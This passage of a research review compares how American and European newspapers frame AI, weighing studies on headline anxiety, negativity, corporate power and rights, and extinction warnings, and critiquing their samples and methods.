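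Language could still explain part of the divide. Spanish usually leaves out subject pronouns, so counting pronouns in headlines would make Spanish papers look calmer than English ones. Counting them in English translations would not fully solve this, because the translation software would decide where the pronouns go. House style matters too. Sanguinetti and Palomo connect *The Guardian*'s high score with its worldwide readership, its opinion pieces by well-known writers and its need for headlines that do well in search engines.

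Closer reading suggests a smaller gap between an American and a continental European paper. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study in which João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and all three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit described a shared way of talking about AI but did not count how often each paper used it, so their work cannot rule out a difference of degree. Their study does include a Dutch paper, which English-only samples would miss.

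### Did regional newspapers become more anxious?

The best-known result from the index is that, after the launch of ChatGPT, anxiety rose by 61.41% in the five regional papers but fell by 6.82% in the five national ones. Overall, it rose by 10.59%. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that papers which suddenly had to cover AI lacked the expertise to do it calmly.

The 61.41% figure is probably too high. None of the four regional papers with a published figure showed a rise that large, and *Ouest France*, the fifth, published few headlines. If the group figure is an average over headlines, a change in each paper's share of them would explain the discrepancy. Sanguinetti and Palomo's growth rates imply that the regional papers published about 100 headlines on AI before the launch and about 480 after it. *La Voz de Galicia*, the least anxious paper, published 79 of the earlier headlines. Its output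 then doubled, but the other papers' output grew much faster, so it published only about a third of the later ones.

If *La Voz de Galicia* had always scored 2 and the other regional papers had always scored 4, the regional average would have risen 37%, from about 2.5 to about 3.4, without any newspaper changing its headlines.

The changes at individual papers are also unreliable. Apart from *La Voz de Galicia*, the regional papers published only about two dozen headlines between them before the launch, so the 49.5% rise at the *San Francisco Chronicle* is measured from a very small baseline. The American pair also fits the proposed explanation badly. Both papers published about 10.7 times as many headlines after the launch as before it, yet anxiety rose at the *Chronicle* and fell at *The New York Times*. A sudden rush of AI stories therefore cannot explain the difference. Newsroom expertise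 is a reasonable guess, but one pair of newspapers is not enough to confirm it.

### Negative about AI, or negative about everything?

Piper and Pearman compared whole articles and also asked whether newspapers that seem worried about AI are simply gloomy. Their North American sample was 2,832 AI articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *The Globe and Mail*. The morals that language models drew from these articles leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. Morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation were more common in the Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern papers.

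Their first test adjusted for tone, which cut the North American lead in cautionary morals from 15.1 to 5.0 points. An invented example shows how tone alone can produce such a lead. Suppose that in every region, 80% of negative articles and 40% of all others carry a cautionary moral. If 33% of articles are negative in one region and 14% in another, about 53% of articles in the first and 46% in the second will carry a cautionary moral. Editors in the first region will seem more wary of AI, though articles of the same tone are equally likely to carry one in both regions.

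For the second test, Piper and Pearman took 1,000 articles per region from their search results that were not mainly about AI. If American journalists were worried about AI in particular, the gap between them and everyone else should have been widest in stories about AI, but it was not.

| Share of articles with a negative tone | North America | Other regions | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% | 18 to 20 |
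| Not mainly about AI | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% | 16 to 26 |

North American articles about AI were less negative than other North American articles, which fits a generally negative press better than a special fear of AI. Political reporting is one source of that negativity, since American political reporters are expected to look for conflict and failure. Piper and Pearman found that North American AI stories were most negative when they touched on politics, followed by media, entertainment and law. Stories about health care, semiconductors, retail and finance were more positive.

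Both tests have a flaw that weakens the conclusion. According to the instructions printed with the paper, the language models were asked how each story represented AI, not what its tone was. The comparison articles all contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", but sometimes only in passing or in the name of an airline. A negative rating may therefore reflect the general mood of the story, as Piper and Pearman assume, or a stray remark about AI.

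The first test has the opposite problem. A reporter who thinks AI is dangerous will naturally portray it negatively, so comparing only articles that portray AI equally negatively removes some of the concern the test is meant to detect. The remaining 5.0 points therefore probably understate special concern about AI, while the original 15.1 points probably overstate it. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what causes what.

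An article counted as cautious if any of its moral keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "safety", "privacy", "fairness", "justice" and "trust". A story about a biased hiring program and a story about machines escaping control would both qualify, and so might a promotional story about a trustworthy product. The lead in caution therefore cannot show whether American newspapers focus more on rights or on catastrophe.

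### What a sample without Europe leaves open

Piper and Pearman compare North American newspapers with outlets that include *China Daily*, which the Chinese state owns, and *Al Jazeera English*, which Qatar funds. A newspaper that routinely criticises governments and companies will look negative next to these. German, French or British newspapers might look just as negative. If a third of their AI articles had a negative tone, the North American figure would be ordinary for a Western press. If the European share were 15%, American newspapers would stand out, and if it were 45%, American coverage would be less negative than European coverage, contrary to the common impression. Piper and Pearman's data are compatible with all three possibilities.

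*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the largest study that points to a gloomier American press. Ittefaq and colleagues analysed 38,787 articles from 12 countries, published from 2010 to 2023. Piper and Pearman cite the study for the finding that North American news was more negative about AI than news from other regions, but they criticise its methods because topic models and word lists don't capture the story an article tells. A regional average can also hide large differences between newspapers.

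Freie Universität Berlin (2026) describes a study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles from twelve major newspapers, six from the global North and six from the global South. The study compares these two groups, so its design cannot show how European and American coverage differ.

### A commercial count from 2026

More recent figures come from Carma, a company that sells media analysis to communications departments. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles that Carma evaluated from January to June 2026, from 500 outlets in 45 markets. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. Sanchis attributes the change to worries about military uses, cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits and jobs.

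Sanchis writes that European outlets portrayed the risks of AI as more severe than outlets elsewhere did, while those in the Americas were measured and rarely alarmist. This is the only result here that covers the period after 2024, and it includes outlets from France, Germany, Spain and Portugal as well as the United Kingdom.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The "Americas" combine the United States and Canada with Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela, so a moderate average could hide more alarmed coverage in US outlets. The sample of 6,006 articles from 45 markets averages about 133 per market. Sanchis does not explain how Carma coded severity or how often its coders agreed. The comment beside the European risk chart is a copy of the one beside the opportunities chart, and it discusses Italy, which the risk chart does not show. The fall in positive coverage may also partly reflect a change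 in the sample, because Carma's report on 2025, *Hype, hope or harm?*, used 12,000 articles from 37 markets.

Carma's data suggest that academic comparisons should control for whose views an article features. Coverage featuring chief executives was far more positive than coverage featuring any other group, and articles featuring journalists' own views had the highest share of negative ones. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, similarly found that their tone became more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools. Overall, their tone was generally cautious, and they paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future.

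A business newspaper that quotes many executives may therefore seem less worried about AI than a general newspaper in the same city. If a sample includes more business titles from one side of the Atlantic, that alone could produce a difference in tone. Zai and colleagues' hand coding recorded who spoke for or against AI, so separate figures for each country would show whether American and European journalists differ in tone or only in how often they quote the industry.

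## Do European newspapers stress corporate power, democracy and rights?

Studies of continental newspapers in their own languages find a good deal of coverage of threats to democracy, less of rights and little of corporate power. German newspapers give more space to business news than to any of these. American newspapers, meanwhile, have produced some of the best-known reporting on biased and intrusive software. Nobody has yet coded continental and American newspapers with the same categories for power, democracy and rights, so the size of any difference is unknown.

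Corporate power, democracy and rights need separate treatment because a newspaper can stress one and ignore the others. An article on fake videos of politicians is about democracy, but it may blame anonymous pranksters and never mention a company. An article on a welfare office's biased software is about rights, and the state is responsible for the harm.

### Business news in Germany and the Netherlands

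The most detailed continental figures come from Germany. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) covers 4,968 articles that named AI in the headline or opening paragraph, published from 2018 to 2021 in 34 national, regional and specialist outlets. Software grouped the articles' words into 26 topics. Two coders agreed on names for 25 of these, which the researchers sorted into six perspectives. The totals below add up the published topic shares for each perspective, and the unnamed topic makes up the rest.

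| Perspective | Number of topics | Share of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 7 | 32.4% |
| Science | 4 | 17.7% |
| Politics | 4 | 14.7% |
| Arts and culture | 4 | 10.8% |
| Ethics and society | 3 | 10.2% |
| Technology | 3 | 10.0% |

The topics closest to the power and rights frame received little coverage. Ethics made up 3.8% of the coverage and guidelines and regulation 4.2%, compared with 5.5% for trade fairs and other events. Even a generous count that includes social media and general politics reaches only about 17%, roughly half the economy's share. Regional newspapers focused more on local events, which made up 12.5% of their AI coverage, while ethics made up 3.3%.

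Kieslich and colleagues conclude that potentially critical reporting played only a secondary role. But topic models are poor at distinguishing praise from criticism, so an article attacking an AI company's market power would count as economic news. Even so, most of the topics German readers encountered did not concern corporate power, democracy or rights.

An earlier German study by Fischer and Puschmann, summarised by Kieslich and colleagues, covered more than 16,000 articles from 2005 to 2020. Business accounted for 42.5%, society and politics for 31.5% and technology for 26%. Society and politics look larger here partly because the study used only three categories. It also searched for "algorithms" and "machine learning" as well as AI, and a report on an unfair credit score may well mention an algorithm without using the term "artificial intelligence".

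Both German samples end before the launch of ChatGPT. The project behind the 2022 study has continued, and according to MeMo:KI's *Media analysis*, it has examined the 34 German outlets with the widest reach every month since 2021. Separate figures for ethics, regulation and company news after 2022 would show whether the emphasis on business lasted. In July 2026, Braun and Eckert's *Hype vs. Doom* described a public debate that swings between promises of salvation and visions of dystopia. Neither extreme is about rights or company power, but Braun and Eckert were reporting on a workshop about AI journalism at a German media research institute and did not count articles.

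Dutch newspapers give the common view slightly more support. Vergeer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press*, studied articles about AI in all the country's newspapers from 2000 to 2018. Coverage grew from 2014 and included many topics, with football-playing robots appearing throughout the period. Technology giants and fake news became more prominent in the later years, while the tone stayed balanced between positive and negative.

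Articles about technology giants and fake news can address corporate power and democracy, but an article about Google may instead be about a new phone. Kieslich and colleagues also list Vergeer among the researchers who found that companies were the dominant spokespeople. The Dutch data end in 2018, just as a major software scandal in the Netherlands was coming to light.

### Democracy in four newspapers

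The best support for the common view comes from González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*. They collected every article that mentioned AI in January 2024 from *El País* (Spain), *Público* (Portugal), *Le Figaro* (France) and *Le Soir* (French-speaking Belgium). The 290 articles contained 271 statements about a risk, which they sorted by hand into 14 categories. The largest category, with 25% of the statements, was the manipulation of public opinion, which covers false news, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), interference in elections, and control by companies and governments over what people can read.

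| Share of each newspaper's risk statements | *El País* | *Público* | *Le Soir* | *Le Figaro* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 25% | 16% | 10% | 42% |
| Loss of privacy and security | 4% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Greater inequality | 8% | 12% | 10% | Not given |
| Use of content without permission | 11% | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| General disorder and uncertainty | 22% | 12% | 8% | 2% |

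(The paper elsewhere gives the last figure for *El País* as 25%.)

The power and rights frame accounts for roughly 37% of statements in *El País*, 40% in *Público*, 43% in *Le Soir* and 52% in *Le Figaro*. These totals add the first three rows and, for *Le Soir*, the 13% of statements about the dominance of economic interests. They rise to 48%, 64%, 53% and 62% if the use of content without permission is also included, since copyright is a legal right too. On either count, power, democracy and rights made up a large part of what these newspapers wrote about the risks of AI.

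Events that month may have inflated these figures. A World Economic Forum report had just named misinformation among the greatest risks to humanity, and news agencies linked misinformation to the 2024 elections, in which billions of people were due to vote. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles a few days before the month began, which helps to explain why unauthorised use of content ranked so high, particularly in *Público*. Both risks also affect newspapers themselves, since publishers compete with false news and own the content that AI companies copy, so editors might give them more space than readers would.

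The samples are also small, averaging 68 statements per newspaper. At that size, a share of 42% could reflect a true figure anywhere between about 30% and 54%. González-Arias and López-García settled doubtful cases by discussion and report no measure of intercoder agreement, so it is unclear whether other coders would have distinguished opinion manipulation from general disorder in the same way.

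They conclude that national contexts shape how the press presents AI risk. With only one newspaper per country, though, the data cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the newspaper. *Le Figaro* and *Le Soir* share a language and much of their news agency copy, yet *Le Figaro* gave opinion manipulation four times the share that *Le Soir* did. *Le Figaro* is conservative and *Le Soir* progressive, and that difference may matter as much as the difference in country.

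The sample includes no American newspapers, but English-language newspapers also cover this theme. Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks*, combined software with a close reading of 400 articles, drawn from 5,423 that American and British outlets published between 2010 and 2021. He identified four kinds of risk: privacy invasion and surveillance, biased data and discrimination, cybersecurity, and "information disorder", which includes misinformation.

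One of Nguyen's examples is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British political consultancy exploited the personal data of millions of Facebook users. *The Observer* in London and *The New York Times* broke the main story together in 2018. Nguyen credits the wide coverage with putting privacy and manipulation on the public agenda, and Congress summoned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to answer questions. The scandal involved company power, democracy and rights, and newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic reported it.

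### Companies as culprits and as sources

Complaints about the power of companies are harder to find in the continental samples. In the January 2024 coverage of four newspapers, the dominance of economic interests was a leading risk only in *Le Soir*. Some statements about opinion manipulation also concerned companies, but González-Arias and López-García counted them together with false news by others. The German count has no topic for market power. Allaham and colleagues dropped their category for structure and power, so their 27-country study cannot show how common such complaints are.

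English-language newspapers have blamed companies often enough for such stories to form their own group. *Robots vs algorithmes* (Crépel and Cardon, 2022) is in French, but it studies 29,342 English-language articles published between 2015 and 2019 by 27 American and 20 British news sources. Crépel and Cardon labelled 2,000 headlines by hand, trained software to recognise headlines that criticised some form of AI or algorithm, and checked its results. The software found 2,091 such articles, 7.1% of the total. Crépel and Cardon then mapped which terms occurred together in the critical articles.

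The largest group of critical articles (22%) dealt with the algorithms of Facebook, YouTube, Google and similar sites. *The New York Times* called YouTube "the Great Radicalizer", and *The Independent* reported that Google would not change search results that denied the Holocaust. In stories like these, newspapers blame a company for harming public debate, which combines the concerns about corporate power and democracy commonly associated with Europe.

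Such criticism was still a small part of AI news, at about 1.6% of all the articles (22% of 7.1%). The true share is probably higher, because the software judged only headlines, and a highly critical article can have a neutral headline. Crépel and Cardon also warn that their set of critical articles is neither exhaustive nor representative. They do not publish separate figures for the two countries, so it is unclear whether the American or the British share was larger.

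A more recent study, *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026), also found companies more prominent in English-language articles than in Spanish ones. It compared 836 English-language articles with 826 Spanish ones, published between 2019 and 2024. Paganoni and Becerra fitted a 20-topic model to each language, grouped the topics into six broad narratives and read representative articles closely. Articles about Google, Apple or LinkedIn quietly collecting people's data were much more common in English, as were articles about police use of facial recognition. The English-language articles about investment and competition between technology companies had no real counterpart in Spanish.

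Companies are prominent in the English sample, but surveillance stories portray them as intruders and business stories portray them as competitors. Paganoni and Becerra describe the business coverage as full of euphoria and heavily reliant on press releases and sponsored articles. A simple count of articles about AI companies would combine both kinds of story and could mistake an investor's column for criticism of corporate power.

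The comparison is a weak test of how European and American newspapers differ. The Spanish-language sources are four newspapers from Argentina, two from Mexico, one from Chile and only two from Spain, *El País* and *20 Minutos*. Because each source was limited to 100 articles, the two from Spain supplied at most 200 of the 826 articles. The English sample combines four American newspapers with four British, three Australian and one Canadian. The result would support the idea that European newspapers stress rights if the British papers wrote most of the surveillance stories, but would count against it if the American papers did.

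Magalhães and Smit closely read one American newspaper, *The New York Times*, and one Dutch newspaper, *De Volkskrant*. According to the University of Manchester, they found continuing power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens in both. If *De Volkskrant* had stressed company power much more, they should have noticed it, even without a count.

Magalhães argues that journalists serve the interests of the largest technology companies when they present AI as unavoidable, as both newspapers did, and that the newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. An article can therefore describe corporate power without using the full power and rights frame. It may identify a problem and a cause, but if it presents the technology as unstoppable, it offers no remedy beyond adjusting to it.

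Companies also supply much of the news. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI centred on the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and that about a third of the sources came from industry. Later researchers disagree about what the study implies for rights. Crépel and Cardon cite it as evidence that ethical questions and problems such as discrimination get too little attention. Zai and colleagues cite it as finding that ethics was among the most discussed issues, particularly in left-leaning outlets. Both can be true if product news fills most of the space and ethics is prominent in the rest.

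Zai and colleagues found a similar mix of speakers in their hand coding. Journalists voiced 62.6% of the frames, business speakers 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Excluding journalists, business speakers narrowly led scientists, with about 36% of the remaining frames to about 31%. Business speakers and politicians were the most euphoric about AI, while citizens, interest groups and experts from outside science were the most critical.

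Company voices are less common where the subject is risk. In the January 2024 coverage of the four newspapers, representatives of technology companies made 11% of the risk statements in *Le Figaro*, 9% in *El País* and none in *Público*. The articles' own writers made 35% of the statements overall. *Le Soir* relied most on researchers and experts, who made 38% of its statements. These figures do not contradict the British ones. A company has little reason to talk about the dangers of its product, so companies will always appear less often in a sample of risk statements than in a sample of all AI news. The industry mostly influences how much of the coverage is about risk.

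### Biased software on both sides of the Atlantic

American newspapers often report on rights. Nguyen found that surveillance and discrimination were clear themes of American and British coverage. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage of AI became more critical over the 2010s, and three of the four outlets they studied are American.

Among the rights stories on Crépel and Cardon's map, those about facial recognition attracted the most criticism. They accounted for 10% of the critical articles and rose sharply in 2019. Smaller groups, each with 1% to 4%, covered predictive software in policing and the courts, software that profiles people, and algorithms in health care. Crépel and Cardon cite a 2019 *Washington Post* report on a medical algorithm that favoured white patients over sicker black patients.

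The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, compared the program's scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with their records over the following two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind the program replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

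The story fits the power and rights frame closely because it involves a secret formula, a private company and people who could not easily challenge their scores. It also reached Europe, where *The Independent* ran a headline in June 2016 about biased criminal justice software used across the United States. When a European newspaper reports an American abuse, the article counts toward the European total for rights, even though the original reporting may have been American.

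Europe has scandals of its own, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair is the most serious. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits, which ruined many families. Its software scored applications for risk, and applicants could score higher if they lacked Dutch nationality. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws did much to expose the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

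The scandal over biased software that brought down the Dutch government gave journalists in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe a concrete reason to connect automated decisions with citizens' rights. American newspapers have had no equivalent story at home. French newspapers had a smaller case in 2019, when the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival. The German press was also paying attention to privacy before the current interest in AI. Nguyen cites von Pape and colleagues (2017), who found that German newspapers covered organisations' use of personal data critically and in increasing detail.

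These cases make it plausible that European newspapers emphasise rights, but they don't establish how much. The Dutch affair was mainly about a state, its officials and a harsh benefits law, so it doesn't support the claim about corporate power. Local scandals had not obviously changed how newspapers wrote about AI in general by January 2024. González-Arias and López-García noted that none of the risks covered in the four newspapers they studied particularly affected any one of the countries. The newspapers wrote about worldwide dangers, often with American companies at the centre.

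In the Spanish-language sample, coverage of rights appears to focus more on law than on victims. Paganoni and Becerra found that European regulation, including the EU AI Act, was more prominent there than in English. This could partly be due to timing. They collected the Spanish articles through the newspapers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories, and the Act passed its main stages in late 2023 and 2024. Most of the newspapers were also Latin American, so their coverage of European law is weak evidence of how Europeans frame AI. These newspapers may have covered the Act simply because it was the first general law of its kind.

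The categories and the pooling of countries in these studies probably hide some of the reporting on rights. Zai and colleagues found that ethics and morality was the least common of their six frames, in both the hand coding and the automated analysis. This is weaker evidence against an emphasis on rights than it looks, because their codebook puts concrete harms such as loss of privacy under the critical version of the progress frame, and demands for regulation under public accountability. An article about an illegal use of personal data could therefore have counted toward the progress frame. Pooling the four countries could also have hidden a high German figure for ethics behind low figures elsewhere.

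The search terms matter even more for the comparison between continents. Zai and colleagues found their articles by searching for AI by name, as did Kieslich and colleagues. A report on the Dutch affair could easily discuss parents, the tax office and discrimination without mentioning AI. Crépel and Cardon, by contrast, included "algorithm" in their search of American and British newspapers, which let them find stories about software in courts and hospitals.

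Comparing the German figures with the American and British ones therefore makes the English-language press look more concerned with rights, relative to the German press, than it is. A fair test would search newspapers from both continents for "algorithm" and its equivalents in every language, and for the Dutch affair and COMPAS by name.

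## Do American newspapers stress catastrophe?

American newspapers gave catastrophe little space before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Warnings about AI became much more common over the following six months, but many concerned fraud or cheating rather than human extinction. Since then, catastrophe has been one theme among several, and business news has probably remained a much larger one. The only direct figures on extinction are slight evidence against the common view, since 9.0% of European harm articles mentioned it, compared with 6.7% of North American ones.

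### Before ChatGPT

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) hand-coded 399 articles for *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. The articles appeared between January 2009 and September 2018 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *USA Today* and the *New York Post*. Business and the economy was the main topic in about 35% of them, science and technology in 24% and politics in 12%. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5%.

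These newspapers probably mentioned risks about as often as benefits. The researchers' best-known result is that more articles mentioned benefits (52.9%) than risks (47.6%). But they also sorted the same articles into four groups, with 96 mentioning only benefits, 89 only risks, 99 both and 115 neither. By that count, 195 articles mentioned benefits and 188 mentioned risks, a gap that chance could easily produce.

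The articles most often mentioned the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy as risks. Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk, on a three-point scale. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Threats to human existence, runaway AI and unforeseeable risks scored low, so readers who read about extinction usually learned little about how it might happen.

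*The New York Times* dominates these results. It supplied 1,475 of the roughly 2,200 to 2,500 articles from which the sample came, while the *New York Post* supplied 14. The total is approximate because the study's stated total does not match the sum of its counts for each newspaper.

In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) studied 1,039 articles on AI and automation published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage over the whole period. They arranged the frames they found on a scale from the hopeful "Gate to heaven", in which machines free people from work, to "Frankenstein's monster", in which people have already lost control. One of the three most common frames was "Helping hand", in which AI is simply a useful tool.

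The "Frankenstein's monster" frame differs from the catastrophe frame. Cools and colleagues define "Frankenstein's monster" as a threat to humankind or to what it means to be human, but their example is a machine that takes over jobs, and the frame was especially prominent in articles about work. Its frequency therefore doesn't show how common extinction stories are, because many of the articles counted are about unemployment.

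*Contending Frames*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traced four frames through news articles and found that the one about economic opportunity peaked later than the others. This suggests that threat came first. But the date of a frame's peak doesn't show its share of AI news, so threat stories could have peaked early and still been rare.

*Disappointment or hype?*, by Lilla Vicsek, Katalin Feher and Dennis Nguyen, is the most detailed study of the American press just before ChatGPT. Coders read 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 that had AI as a central topic: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Nine in ten dealt mainly with the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them.

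| Problem mentioned | Share of the 208 articles |
|---|---|
| Technical shortcomings | 53% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
| Bias, marginalisation and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance or privacy | 20% |
| Unforeseen risk or runaway AI | 9% |

The second, third and fourth rows are close to the power and rights frame, and each is more than twice as large as the last row, which is the closest to catastrophe. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. So in that year, these three American newspapers stressed the concerns people usually call European. But it was a quiet year for AI news, and it ended five months before ChatGPT appeared.

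### How ChatGPT changed the coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The sample contains 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, of which eight are American, five British and five Indian. Software labelled the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

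The labels are "semantic frames", a linguistic term with a narrower meaning than "news frame". A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, along with the roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a frame called Warning, with a speaker and a topic. Ryazanov and colleagues counted the frames related to danger, including risk, weapons, crime and deception. Two people also read 400 of the sentences containing these frames, and the ranges in the table give their separate results.

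| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31% to 35% | 64% to 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13% to 16% | 28% to 30.5% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. The average number of AI mentions per article rose from 8.8 before the launch to 11.8 after it, which gave articles more chances to include a word like "risk". If danger words occurred at random, the share of articles without one would have dropped from 62.3% to 53% (62.3% raised to the power 11.8/8.8). About 47% of articles would then have contained one even if journalists had not become more worried. The measure in the third row avoids this problem, and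 it still rose by about a quarter.

The general problem frame became less common, while the Warning frame became about three times as common. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the rise in coverage of dangers caused by AI to specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, and the rest to vague references to "AI risks". Such a reference might suggest extinction to one reader and lost jobs to another, so it can't simply be counted as an example of the catastrophe frame.

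This evidence does not isolate American newspapers, because Ryazanov and colleagues did not publish separate danger figures for the three countries. They also left out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* because of their paywalls. The Indian sites published little about AI before the launch and roughly ten times as much afterward, so part of the shift may reflect a change in who was writing. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the best-known warning that AI could cause human extinction.

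### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public warnings brought catastrophe into the headlines in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 350 people signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also prominently listed the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

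*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, calls the statement the most successful effort of its kind at capturing media attention. Nobody seems to have counted how many American and continental newspapers covered either warning, or whom they quoted. A rough search described on a University of Nottingham blog found over 2,000 English-language items on AI and existential risk since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The rest can't be treated as American coverage, because they include all other English-language sources, such as news agencies and Indian and Australian papers.

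Two American reports clearly use the catastrophe frame, though both also point out that the people sounding the alarm make the technology. Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), in *The New York Times*, opened with industry leaders who feared the technology "they were building". *The Washington Post*'s report, which the American Bankruptcy Institute reposted as *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction' on Par with Nukes, Tech Leaders Say*, opened with a chorus of alarms from "the very people creating the technology".

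The statement's brevity probably shaped the coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Journalists therefore received a warning of a very large danger with no explanation of how it might arise. The low specificity that Chuan and colleagues found in earlier extinction stories may have had a similar cause, since reporters can hardly be more precise than the people they quote.

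The pause letter gave journalists more choice of frame. Researchers interviewed some of the experts who had signed it for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and found that their reasons varied widely. A few shared the letter's concern with human survival. Many others were more worried about present problems, among them the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who valued the letter for saying that AI is too important to leave to the free market. A newspaper that reported that a thousand experts feared extinction would have misdescribed many of them. It could instead have put the letter in the power and rights frame by quoting Vardi at length, since his argument is about corporate power.

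The study by Magalhães and Smit is the only known comparison of American and continental European newspapers that spans both warnings. Nuclear comparisons in the Dutch newspaper it covers suggest that talk of extinction had spread from America to Europe by September 2023.

There is less research on later coverage, but it doesn't suggest that catastrophe became the main theme. Lee and Park, in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* most often discussed societal and economic impacts. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of established American media, lists existential risk as one of five fears, alongside disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental costs. In *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, 18.3% of headlines were positive and 5.1% were negative,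 and strongly framed headlines leaned towards opportunity. The abstract doesn't specify which countries the headlines came from.

### Do catastrophe stories hide present harms?

Critics of catastrophe coverage say it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. They also say it helps AI companies, because it makes their products seem very powerful and because rules against distant dangers cost companies less than rules against current ones.

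The media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic". According to Nielsen's summary of her work in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, this panic draws attention to extinction and away from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* adds that dystopian depictions of generative AI have far outweighed utopian ones.

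In its strong form, the first charge is that stories about extinction replace stories about present harm. The counts give little support to this. If North American outlets mentioned harm as often as the 27-country sample as a whole, extinction stories made up about one in 40 of their AI articles, too few to displace much other coverage. Rights harms were about five times as common as extinction.

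The 2023 figures are consistent with this. If Ryazanov and colleagues' categories don't overlap, subtracting the vague threats leaves the specific ones, which rose from between 15% and 22% of danger sentences to about 36%. Vague threats grew too. Total coverage also grew more than sixfold, so the number of articles that mentioned some danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Because total coverage of AI can grow, one story doesn't have to displace another.

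The weaker claim, that extinction stories get the most prominent places, is harder to dismiss. These studies all count a front-page report and a short item on an inside page as one article each. But a story about a warning signed by the heads of the leading laboratories may reach far more readers than a dozen careful reports on hiring software. A study that weighted articles by placement or readership could show that the critics are right, even if the article counts stayed the same. Whether extinction stories make readers care less about present harms is a separate question that would require an experiment.

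Nielsen, who then directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thinks favorable, business-focused coverage is a larger problem than coverage of catastrophe. He cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive about AI and framed it in economic terms. If he is right, coverage of present harms competes for space mainly with news of product launches and investment.

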